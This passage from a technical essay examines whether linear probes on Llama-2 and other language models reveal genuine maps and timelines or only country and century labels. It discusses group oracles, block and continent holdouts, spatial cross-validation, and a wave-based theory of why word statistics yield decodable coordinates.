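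The swap could serve as a control task for maps. If a probe on Llama-2 did as well on the swapped map as on the real one, its score on the real map would be no evidence that the model arranges countries geographically. If it did worse on the swapped map, the size of the gap would reflect whether the model confuses countries that are close together, because mistaking a Belgian town for a French one causes a small error on the real map and might cause an error of thousands of kilometres on the swapped one.

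Nobody seems to have published this control for a language model's map. Liétard and colleagues came closest, but they shuffled the coordinates city by city, so two French cities usually received unrelated positions and a feature for France did not help the probe. Their control shows how much better the probes do on real coordinates than on shuffled ones, but not how much of that success comes from country labels.

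A probe could score well on the swapped map even if the model also has an accurate one. If a network encodes both accurate latitude and country features, a probe could fit either map perfectly by taking the latitude and adding a correction for each country. The swap can show that country labels are sufficient to explain a score, but other tests are needed to determine whether they actually explain it.

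### How much country and century account for

Country features would produce a good map of the real world because countries are small compared with the distances between them. The share of a target's variance that lies between groups is called $\eta^2$:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of items in group $g$ and $\bar y_g$ is their average. In the three-country example it is 0.94. On Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out world places, Barenholtz found an $\eta^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude between countries. For year of death, it was 0.996 between centuries.

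He then scored a group oracle, which predicts each item's value as the average of the training items in its true group. The table compares the oracle with probes on GloVe's static word vectors and on two language models. The within-group columns give the correlation between predictions and true values after subtracting each group's average from both, so a predictor that used only the group would score 0.

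| Predictor | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Within continents | Within countries | $R^2$, year of death | Within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Country or century oracle | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.82 | – | 1.00 | – |

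The oracle scores well above Llama-2-7B, so a predictor could match the model's overall score without information finer than the country. For dates, a predictor could match the model without even knowing the century. Barenholtz calculates that knowing only which of three eras a person died in (before 500, from 500 to 1400, or later) would give an $R^2$ of 0.80, slightly above the model's 0.78.

He also replaced each prediction from the Llama-2 probe with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discards all the probe's information about positions within countries, yet it raised $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Averaging would also improve a true map with random errors, because the errors partly cancel, so the improvement is weaker evidence against a map than it seems.

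The low within-group correlations need a similar correction. If the places in a country span 500 km and a probe is typically wrong by 760 km, it will order them poorly even if its errors are pure noise around a true map. We can estimate how poorly. Let $w = 1 - \eta^2$ be the share of variance within groups and $e = 1 - R^2$ the share that the probe gets wrong. If the errors are independent of one another and of the true positions, the expected within-group correlation is about

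$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{w}{w+e}}.$$

For year of death, $w$ is 0.004 and $e$ is 0.22, so the formula gives a within-century correlation of 0.13, close to Llama-2-7B's 0.12. A blurred timeline would order people within centuries about as badly as the model does, so the weak ordering is not evidence for century labels over a timeline. For places, however, the formula gives 0.50 for latitude and 0.45 for longitude, well above the observed 0.35 and 0.23. This shortfall suggests that the probe sorts places into countries better than it locates places within them.

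### Taking the country out of the activations

Barenholtz tested the role of country labels more directly by removing them. Let $G$ be a matrix with a row for each place, a column for each country, and a single 1 in each row to mark the country the place is in. He fitted a matrix $C$ that predicts the activations $A$ from $G$, and kept the remainder:

$$A_{\text{rest}} = A - GC.$$

In effect, this subtracts the country's average activation from the activation for each place, and the century's average from the activation for each historical figure. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations for places, and less than 4% for historical figures. New probes trained on what remained had an $R^2$ of 0.01 or less for latitude, longitude and year of death in both Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B.

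$R^2$ would collapse even for a network that stored every latitude exactly. In the three-country example, such a network would keep only the numbers 5 and −5 after the subtraction, and its $R^2$ would fall from 1 to 0.06. On the real data, only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so no probe on the remainder could score much above 0.04. The drop in $R^2$ reflects the fact that countries account for most of the variance, and doesn't show in what form the model stores location.

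The ordering of places within countries is more informative, and it suggests that the activations encode position as well as country. On the remainder from Llama-2-7B, the new probe's within-country correlation was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23 before the subtraction. Pythia's correlations rose to 0.47 and 0.49. The $R^2$ of 0.01 is consistent with this, because a correlation of 0.55 accounts for 30% of the variance within countries, which is only 4% of the total variance, so the probe explains about 1% of the total.

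The correlation can rise after a subtraction because the ordinary probe minimizes total squared error, nearly all of which depends on getting the country right, so positions within countries have little effect on its weights. The subtraction also uses the true country of every test place, so confusing one country with another no longer adds to the new probe's error, and all its weights can be fitted to differences within countries. Llama-2 therefore contains a good deal more local geography than the standard probe reveals.

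A single set of weights orders places in all countries, which suggests that the model has a direction for "further north" that it shares across countries. This is some of the best evidence for a map in the dispute, since country labels alone would not produce this ordering. It isn't proof, because the probe trained on places from nearly every country and could have added up a separate direction for each, just as a probe could combine separate directions for cities and landmarks. Fitting the within-country probe on some countries and scoring it on others would settle whether the direction is shared.

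The other reason is that the same confound applies within countries, at the level of states and provinces. Much of the variance within countries comes from large ones, and a feature for each American state would put Minnesota's towns north of Texas's without any finer map. Many of the names include the state or province. But word associations seem to explain only part of the ordering. When Barenholtz also removed what static word vectors could predict beyond the country, Llama-2's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same share of variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. For historical figures, the correlation within centuries fell from only 0.13 to 0.03.

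### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

If a probe can read only country features, it cannot place a country left out of its training data. That country's feature is 0 for every training item, so the penalty on large weights keeps its weight at 0, and the probe predicts the average of the training data. In the example, a probe trained without the northern country would put both of that country's towns at 25 degrees, the average of 40 and 10. A probe on a network with a real latitude direction could do better, so Gurnee and Tegmark used block holdouts to distinguish the two cases. They removed one country, century or other block from the probe's training data, scored the probe on that block, and repeated this for every block.

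The table gives the proximity error, averaged over blocks. This is the share of predictions that lie closer to an item's true position than the item's own prediction does, and chance is 0.5. In each cell, the first number is the error on the block's test items when the training data included other items from the block, and the second is the error when the training data left out the whole block.

| Dataset | Block left out | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
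|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 / 0.170 | 0.068 / 0.156 | 0.071 / 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.144 / 0.192 | 0.144 / 0.189 | 0.121 / 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.331 / 0.473 | 0.319 / 0.470 | 0.262 / 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.129 / 0.133 | 0.121 / 0.126 | 0.115 / 0.119 |
| Artworks | decade | 0.147 / 0.158 | 0.141 / 0.152 | 0.105 / 0.122 |
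| Headlines | year | 0.258 / 0.264 | 0.223 / 0.235 | 0.182 / 0.200 |

For world places, leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubles the error in every model, but the error stays far below 0.5. This rules out the simplest version of the confound, in which the model has only unrelated country features. Model size makes little difference on unseen countries, where the largest model's error falls between those of the two smaller ones.

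Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for each country left out of the probe's training data against the country's true location and the centre of that data. The probe usually put the country in the right direction from the centre but in the wrong place. They took this as "weak evidence" that the probe reads features the model has learned and memorizes only the conversion from the model's coordinates to degrees. They said the result doesn't fully rule out yes-or-no features, because the model might have a hierarchy of such features that crosses national borders.

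The hierarchy deserves serious attention because continent labels alone could produce an error of about this size. Suppose a predictor uses only the continent label and gives each European place the position of a randomly chosen European place. For any one of these places, about half of Europe's predictions would be closer to its true position than its own prediction. Europe has about 29% of the places in Barenholtz's holdout data, so its proximity error would be roughly 0.15, ignoring predictions from other continents. For Africa, with 7% of the places, it would be about 0.04. Llama-2-70B's average of 0.164 is no better than either figure.

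Features for larger regions seem to exist. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero gave Mistral-7B the names of towns in Britain, Italy and four American states, each followed by its province, state or part of the United Kingdom. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of features, only some of which are active at a time. One feature was high for towns across southern Italy and low for those in the centre and north, though the Italian prompts gave only the town and its province. A probe that had never seen a particular southern province could still use such a feature to place it roughly.

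Liétard and colleagues provide an older test of unseen countries, though they did not present it as one. They predicted the centre points of 249 countries and territories from their names, as well as the locations of cities. Each country appears only once, so every test country is new to the probe. With a linear probe on BERT-large, the error for countries was 46.5% lower than with shuffled coordinates, compared with 55.5% lower for cities. For GPT-2 the reductions were 34.9% and 36.4%. Country labels can't explain the success on countries, although broader features could. In all six models, two cities in the same country also had more similar vectors than two in different countries, so the vectors reflected both country membership and something broader.

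Leaving out a block of training data raises the error much less for dates than for places. Leaving out a century raised the largest model's error on historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119, and leaving out a decade of artworks raised it from 0.105 to 0.122. Unrelated century or decade labels could not easily produce such small increases. However, most missing blocks have training data on both sides, and language changes gradually, so someone who died in 1650 has associations with the decades before and after. A set of overlapping period features would therefore pass the test about as well as a continuous timeline.

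### Leaving out whole continents

Barenholtz left out more at a time, removing each of five continents in turn. He trained a probe on the other four, used it to predict the positions of places in the missing continent, and calculated one $R^2$ over the predictions for all five. For Llama-2-7B, $R^2$ was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on random splits of the same places. The table gives the median errors in degrees.

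| Continent left out | Latitude error | Longitude error |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Americas | 26.6 | 152.5 |
| Asia | 6.5 | 70.3 |
| Europe | 34.4 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 54.4 | 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 3 | 8 |

These results do not contradict Gurnee and Tegmark's, because the tests differ in the size of the held-out block and in the measure. A probe trained without France can still learn from Belgium, Spain and Italy, but without any of Europe it has no nearby places to learn from. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for New York show the same effect. The city has only five boroughs, so leaving one out is comparable to leaving out a continent, and doing so raised the largest model's error to 0.433, not far from chance.

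A prediction in the wrong country can still have a low proximity error if few other predictions are closer to the true location, whereas $R^2$ squares the error in degrees. An $R^2$ below 0 is also less surprising in this test than on a random split, because 0 is the score for guessing the average of all the places, including the missing ones, and a probe has no access to that average. In the three-country example, guessing the training average for each missing country gives an $R^2$ of −1.2. Studies should report the score for this guess, since the probe's result means little without it.

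Even a model with a true map could fail the test, because the probe also has to convert the model's coordinates into degrees. The model's map may be stretched or curved, as most printed world maps are, so a linear conversion fitted to four continents may not hold on the fifth. Longitude adds another difficulty because its scale breaks at 180°, and holding out the Americas leaves no training data from the western end.

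If a model has both a map and labels, a probe trained on it won't necessarily rely mainly on the map. It spreads its weight over everything that predicts latitude in the training data, including features for countries, languages and climates. On a new continent, many of these features are absent or misleading, and the map direction has too little weight to make up for them. Suppose the probe gives the latitude direction half the weight it needs, and the northern country in the example is missing from the training data. Starting from the training average of 25, the probe would place the country at $25 + 0.5 \times (60 - 25) = 42.5$ degrees. This is north of the average but short of the true latitude, much as in Gurnee and Tegmark's plots.

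Misleading features may explain the errors for Oceania. An error of 148 degrees would put Sydney at about the longitude of Paris, and Australian towns resemble those of Britain and North America in their names and language. If this resemblance caused the errors, the probe was relying on cultural labels, but the model could still have held the correct position elsewhere in the activation.

Extrapolation does not explain every failure. Much of Asia lies between Europe and Oceania in longitude, so a probe trained on the other continents had examples on either side, yet it still missed by 70 degrees. Many places in North America and Asia share Europe's latitudes, but the typical error for Europe was 34 degrees. The probe should have done much better if its predictions depended mainly on a clean latitude direction shared by all continents. Llama-2-7B also did no better overall than fixed entity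 vectors from Wikipedia, which scored −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude.

For dates, the language models kept an advantage. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with about the same number of people, and tested the probe on each period after training it on the other four. The $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, 0.11 for Pythia and −0.27 for the entity vectors, which had matched Llama-2-7B on year of death in random splits. The entity vectors' associations were enough to place new people in familiar periods, but probes on the language models generalized better to periods left out of training. This suggests that the models' arrangement of dates is more than a collection of period labels, though an $R^2$ of 0.19 is weak.

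Most of the error came from the two ends of the date range, where the probe had training data on only one side. Llama-2's median error was 509 years for people who died before 1151 and 337 years for those who died after 1814. For deaths between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years, about the same as the 101 years for random splits. Feuerstein and colleagues built time axes from news articles, and these also failed beyond their example dates. They became less accurate as the examples moved further from the days being ordered.

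### Why random splits are generous

Geographers call the tendency of nearby places to have similar values spatial autocorrelation. A common measure is Moran's $I$. If $x_i$ is the value at place $i$, $\bar x$ the average of all $n$ values, and $w_{ij}$ a weight that is large when places $i$ and $j$ are close together, then

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i - \bar x)(x_j - \bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}.$$

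Moran's $I$ is positive when neighbouring places tend to have values on the same side of the average, and close to 0 when location makes no difference. De Sabbata and colleagues calculated it for each entry of Mistral-7B's activations at three layers. About 15% of the entries had a significant $I$ of at least 0.3. Some of this spatial pattern must come from the province or state name in each prompt, which neighbouring towns usually share.

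With a random split, a probe can score well because of such similarity. If a fifth of the places are set aside at random, nearly every test town has training towns close by, often with names in the same language and associations with the same country. The probe was fitted to the coordinates of those towns, so it can place the new town near them if their activations are similar. A high score then shows that similar places have similar activations, which could be true whether the model encodes a map or a list of regions. Gurnee and Tegmark guarded against an extreme case of this in New York by keeping all the buildings of one complex, such as a university, on the same side of the split.

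Environmental scientists have the same problem when they predict, say, soil properties from scattered samples. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) explains that random splits of clustered samples test only how well a model predicts points near its training data. The review *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) cites a case in which random splits made performance estimates up to 40% more optimistic than splits that separated the test and training areas. The simulations in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) gave the most accurate estimates when the test area was far enough away that its values no longer depended on those in the training area.

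Test locations can also be too far from the training locations. The same review describes work in which random splits overestimated the accuracy of maps and some spatial splits severely underestimated it. The right distance depends on where a model will make predictions. For a language model, it depends on the claim being tested. A probe that locates new French towns but fails on an unseen continent can support the claim that location is decodable, but not the claim that the model has one coordinate system for the whole world.

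A sound study of decoded positions or dates should therefore report several splits:

| Items kept out of training | What a good score would rule out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Random names | Memorized individual places or people | Country or century labels |
| All places within a set distance of each test place | Reliance on close neighbours | Country labels, in large countries |
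| Whole countries or centuries | Unrelated country or century labels | Labels for wider regions or periods |
| Whole continents or long periods, with training data on both sides | Most regional or period labels | Gradual changes in culture or vocabulary |
| Continents or periods at the end of the scale | A conversion to degrees or years that works only within the training range | Trends in culture or vocabulary that continue past the range |
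| Positions within some countries, after training on those within others | A separate direction for each country | Regional features that several countries share, such as climate |

Studies should report each result alongside the scores from the group oracle and from guessing the training average, and give the error for each block in kilometres or years. With only five continents, a single average can hide the difference between an error of 7 degrees and one of 54.

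## Why text statistics yield decodable coordinates, and in what shape

Static word vectors contain much of the geography that probes decode from Llama-2, but that doesn't explain why a simple weighted sum should relate counts of neighbouring words to latitude. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Words for two times or places tend to occur together more often the closer the times or places are. If how often they occur together depends only on that distance, the shape of the word vectors can be derived mathematically, and a linear probe can recover the coordinate from the vectors.

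### From word counts to vectors

Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ in a body of text, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur within a few words of each other. For unrelated words, $P_{ij}$ would be about $P_iP_j$. The theory starts from a table $M$ that compares the two:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. For a pair that occurs together twice as often as expected, the entry is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. This is close to the pair's pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association, which is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

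An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of numbers, one for each word, that multiplication by $M$ only rescales: $Mv = \lambda v$. The scale factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues describe the broadest patterns in the table. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that Word2Vec approximately learns these leading eigenvectors. If $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the entry for word $i$ in eigenvector number $\mu$, the vector for that word is

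$$w_i = \big(\sqrt{|\lambda_1|}\,\phi_1(i),\ \sqrt{|\lambda_2|}\,\phi_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{|\lambda_d|}\,\phi_d(i)\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. To predict how the vectors for the months are arranged, one therefore needs the eigenvectors of $M$. Finding them usually takes a computer, but a symmetry in the table makes it possible by hand.

### Circles, curves and sheets

Suppose each month has a coordinate $x_i$ and the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so $M_{ij} = C(|x_i - x_j|)$ for some function $C$. January and March are then as strongly associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words along the calendar by the same amount doesn't change their association.

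Now multiply $M$ by a wave, $\cos(kx)$, where $k$ sets how fast it oscillates. Writing $a$ for the interval $x_j - x_i$, the result for month $i$ is

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\cos(kx_j) = \sum_a C(|a|)\cos\big(k(x_i + a)\big) = \Big[\sum_a C(|a|)\cos(ka)\Big]\cos(kx_i).$$

The last step expands the cosine of a sum. The sine terms cancel because $C$ is the same for an interval forwards and backwards. The number in square brackets is the same for every month, so multiplication only rescales the wave. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and so is $\sin(kx)$.

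If $x$ runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the waves have to join up at the ends, so $k$ must be $\pi n$ for a whole number $n$ of cycles per year. The two waves with $n = 1$ give each month the position $(\cos \pi x, \sin \pi x)$, which is a point on a circle. In English Wikipedia, the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the interval, as $C(a) \sim e^{-|a|/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ sets how far it reaches. For many evenly spaced words, the size of each wave in the vectors is then proportional to

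$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2k_n^2}}.$$

The slowest waves therefore have the largest amplitudes, so the circle they form is the dominant shape. The next pair of waves, with two cycles a year, bends that circle into a saddle.

Historical years lie on a line whose ends don't meet. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. For the sine waves, the condition at the two ends of the line becomes $\tan k = -\sigma k$. The first component mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest, while the second rises and then falls, so together they trace an open, bent curve. Faster waves add ripples, like those Gurnee and others reported in 2025 in a language model that tracks line length.

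Places vary in two dimensions. On a regular grid, the eigenvectors are close to waves across the map, and the places' vectors form a curved sheet that reproduces the middle of the grid well but distorts its edges. Real places are unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that association falls exponentially with distance. The leading eigenvectors again varied slowly across the country.

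Translation symmetry holds only approximately in real text. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which take up a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles. "May" sits away from the other months because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they found the plane of the months' circle.

### Rebuilding a coordinate from waves

None of the components in this theory equals the coordinate $x$. But a linear probe predicts with a weighted sum of components, which here means a sum of waves, and such a sum can approximate almost any function, including $f(x) = x$. On the range from −1 to 1,

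$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sin \pi x - \tfrac12\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13\sin 3\pi x - \dots\Big).$$

The cosine waves get no weight, because they have the same value at $x$ and $-x$ and the coordinate doesn't.

We can calculate how good the approximation is after $N$ sine waves. If the words are spread evenly, the variance of $x$ is 1/3. The $n$th term in the series has a variance of $2/(\pi^2n^2)$, and the terms are uncorrelated, so their shares add up:

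$$R^2 = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{2/(\pi^2n^2)}{1/3} = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n^2}.$$

One wave gives an $R^2$ of 0.61, two give 0.76, three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. It takes seven to exceed the 0.91 that the largest Llama-2 model reached on world places. A high $R^2$ therefore does not necessarily mean that a network stores the coordinate as a single number.

The size of each wave in the vectors doesn't affect an ordinary least squares probe, because the probe can give a faint wave a large weight. A ridge probe penalizes large weights, so it gets less from the faint, fast waves.

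Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result for coordinates whose ends join. When $r$ is large, the share of variance that the best probe on $r$ principal components leaves unexplained falls at least as fast as $1/r$ in one dimension and $1/\sqrt r$ in two. A map needs more components because some of the leading components are diagonal waves, which don't help predict either coordinate. To include seven sine waves in each direction, a probe needs about 150 components, compared with 14 for a single coordinate.

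The joined case is hard for a probe to fit, because the coordinate has to jump from 1 back to −1 where the ends meet. The slow waves on an open line fit much better. If association falls to 37% of its initial strength over half the timeline ($\sigma = 1$), the first wave has $k = 2.03$ and gives an $R^2$ of 0.95 by itself. If association declines very slowly, the first wave approaches $\sin(\pi x/2)$ and gives 0.99. A single direction in the vectors is then very nearly the coordinate, with positions near each end squeezed together. So the theory allows for something close to a stored number, though a high score doesn't require one.

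The slowest waves put items in roughly the right order, and the faster ones correct the spacing. This is a concrete version of what Gurnee and Tegmark inferred from their probes on principal components, which needed fewer components to recover the order of places than to recover their exact positions.

Waves in the vectors are also another possible explanation for Gurnee and Tegmark's results on unseen countries. Suppose the vectors contain only $\sin(\pi x/2)$, and we train a probe on the middle half of the range, from −0.5 to 0.5. The wave is almost straight there, so the probe fits its training data with an $R^2$ of 0.999. At the far end, where $x = 1$, it predicts 0.68, which is in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark's plots show the same pattern, but here it appears even though the vectors contain no country labels. With several waves, the errors outside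 the training range can be much larger, because a sum that matches a straight line inside the range may not stay straight beyond it.

Karkada and colleagues checked the decoding result on Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 randomly chosen years and testing them on 60 others. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. Without a penalty on large weights, the test error spiked when the number of components reached the number of training years, because the probe could then fit every training year exactly. A well-chosen ridge penalty removed the spike.

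### Deleting the links between months

Word vectors can arrange the months in a circle without relying on phrases such as "between March and April". Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to 0, the value for unrelated words, and then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the associations that the researchers had deleted.

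The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. Neighbouring months therefore occur near much of the vocabulary at similar rates, even when the table doesn't record how often the months occur near each other.

In a smaller test, they built a table from only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with the links between months deleted, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. They had identified the seasonal words partly from the vectors for the months, so it is less surprising that a handful were enough. However, adding random words from the vocabulary also reduced the error, though more slowly.

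A simple model shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the time of year, and suppose each seasonal word $i$ has a peak time $t_i$ around which it becomes more frequent:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big[1 + g(t - t_i)\big].$$

Here $g$ is positive near the peak and negative far from it, and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently of one another once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

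$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\big[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big],$$

where $K$ measures how much the seasons of the two words overlap. Translation symmetry now follows from the model instead of being an assumption about the months. It also covers every seasonal word, which makes the pattern hard to destroy. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the links between months changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries.

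The result depends on compression. In the idealised theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words reproduce the table exactly, including the deleted entries, so the months would appear unrelated. Vectors with fewer dimensions can't store every entry separately and have to approximate the table with patterns that many words share. The time of year is one of these patterns, so the vectors fill in associations that the table no longer contains.

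### From word vectors to language models

Karkada and colleagues compared the theory with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that Google released in 2024. They used short prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. The activations for months formed a circle, those for years formed an open curve, and the leading components for US states varied gradually across the country. EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns texts into vectors, showed similar patterns for the states.

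The researchers judged the match between theory and activations mostly by eye, and they chose the theory's two settings for the states by inspection. The activations also reflect how Gemma splits text into tokens. Each digit of a year is a separate token, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For states, the largest component mainly separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

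The proofs apply to word embeddings, which learn only from pairs of words, and they don't show that a transformer must preserve the same eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models learned simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones, so the models may learn the pairwise patterns first and build on them. That is plausible, but the tests on Gemma cover only months, years and 48 states, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset contains 39,585 places.

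A transformer can also use context to distinguish a word's meanings. When Gemma's input contained only the names of the months, "May" stayed out of place on the circle of months through all the layers. When the prompt made clear that the word was a month, its activation moved towards its proper place from layer to layer. A fixed word vector can't do this, because it has to represent both the month and the verb.

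National borders are another difficulty for the theory. Two towns 50 km apart may appear together often if they are in the same country, but rarely if a border and a change of language lie between them. In the extreme case, where association depends only on the towns' countries, each eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue has the same value for every town in a country, so these eigenvectors encode the country but not the position within it. The same mathematics can therefore produce waves or country labels, depending on how association falls with distance inside a country and how sharply it drops at the border. The test on US states avoids this problem because they all lie in one country.

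### Statistics or a map

On this theory, superficial statistics can produce coherent representations of the world, although Gurnee and Tegmark present the two as alternatives. The time of year affects which words people write, so word counts follow a seasonal pattern, and compressing the counts recovers the time of year. Latitude and historical dates could be recovered in the same way.

People who think language models contain maps can take this as support. The deleted months show that the layout is more than a list of remembered pairs, since it supplies relations that were absent from the data. In a comment on jacob_drori's (2024) blog post *There is a globe in your LLM*, whestler makes a related argument that the simplest model that predicts text will resemble reality, because text depends on reality. On this argument, the model could be used to infer the distance between places that no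 text mentions together. The month test is a small example of such inference, although its table still linked each month to thousands of other words.

A sceptic can reply that the inference needs only linear algebra on a table of word counts. Another commenter on the same post, gabrielrecc, expects similar globes from very simple models because of first- and second-order associations between place names. Two words have a second-order association if they share neighbours, even if they never occur together. These associations restore the circle of months. If this is enough for a world model, the text-based maps of 2009 also count, and the term no longer implies the ability to draw reliable inferences on new questions, which Marcus asks for.

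A third commenter, gwern, points out that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Someone sure that word vectors have no world model will conclude that a decodable map in a language model isn't a world model either, while someone impressed by the map may decide that word vectors have one too.

If Karkada and colleagues are right, both sides should expect the same arrangement of vectors, so decoding more coordinates won't settle the dispute. The dispute depends on whether a model computes with that arrangement.

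The recovered coordinate also reflects the text as much as the world, because it follows whatever makes words occur together, and that corresponds only roughly to distance or time. The kinks at the world wars, for example, come from where writers concentrated their attention rather than from how time passed.

### Longitude and the globe

Ernie Davis's complaint that the decoded longitude never joins up concerns the scale that Gurnee and Tegmark chose for their probe. Another probe can avoid the jump at 180° by predicting a position on a globe. If $\varphi$ is latitude, $\theta$ is longitude and the Earth's radius is 1, the three coordinates are

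$$(\cos\varphi\cos\theta,\ \cos\varphi\sin\theta,\ \sin\varphi).$$

Neighbouring places on either side of the 180° line now have almost the same target. jacob_drori trained such a probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places. He first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not correctly name their country. On held-out places, the predicted positions were on average 535 miles (about 860 km) from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

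He concludes that language models contain a fairly good linear representation of a globe. But he also reproduced the flat map from the same model. Both probes would also work on a network with only country labels, because a probe can learn each country's average position on a globe as easily as on a flat map. A probe's success in one format therefore doesn't show that the model uses that format. The selection of places also favours the globe, since a model that can name a place's country is likely to put it in roughly the right region.

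The wave theory predicts that if places were spread evenly around the equator and association depended only on the distance between them, the first two principal components would be $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is longitude. A linear probe could recover both values exactly from these components, but a probe for longitude in degrees would reach an $R^2$ of only 0.61. Training both kinds of probe on the same few principal components and comparing their errors near the 180° line would therefore test whether the model's arrangement closes into a ring. Real towns are very unevenly spread, with few in the middle of the Pacific, so the ring could have a gap.

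### Circles and separate states

The best evidence that language models arrange concepts in circles comes from days of the week and months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such arrangements without specifying in advance which concepts might form them. They used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped the resulting features by similarity, and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. Days and months formed circles in the right order in both models. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century did too, though this may be the bent open curve that Karkada and colleagues predict, since years do not cycle from 1999 back to 1900.

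Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They give latitude and longitude as a possible example of a feature that does split, because each could vary independently of the other. A circle doesn't split this way because its two coordinates depend on each other. For example, if $\cos\theta$ is 1, $\sin\theta$ has to be 0.

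No single direction captures these circles, but they are still easy to read with a linear probe, because a circle lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues trained one to predict two numbers for each day $\alpha$, numbered in order through the week:

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

They then used the probe to change the day in prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the activation to another day's point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

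A circle of seven points need not be a continuous scale. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the space between the days represents intermediate times. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested three models, mainly reporting results from Llama-3.1-8B, and reached a different conclusion. They reproduced the shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

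Moving the activation for a day halfway towards the next day's changed the hour at which the model predicted a train would leave by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim moved the activation around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. After they subtracted the shift that each context caused for all days alike, activations from tens of thousands of web excerpts also clustered around the seven days. They conclude that the days behave as seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

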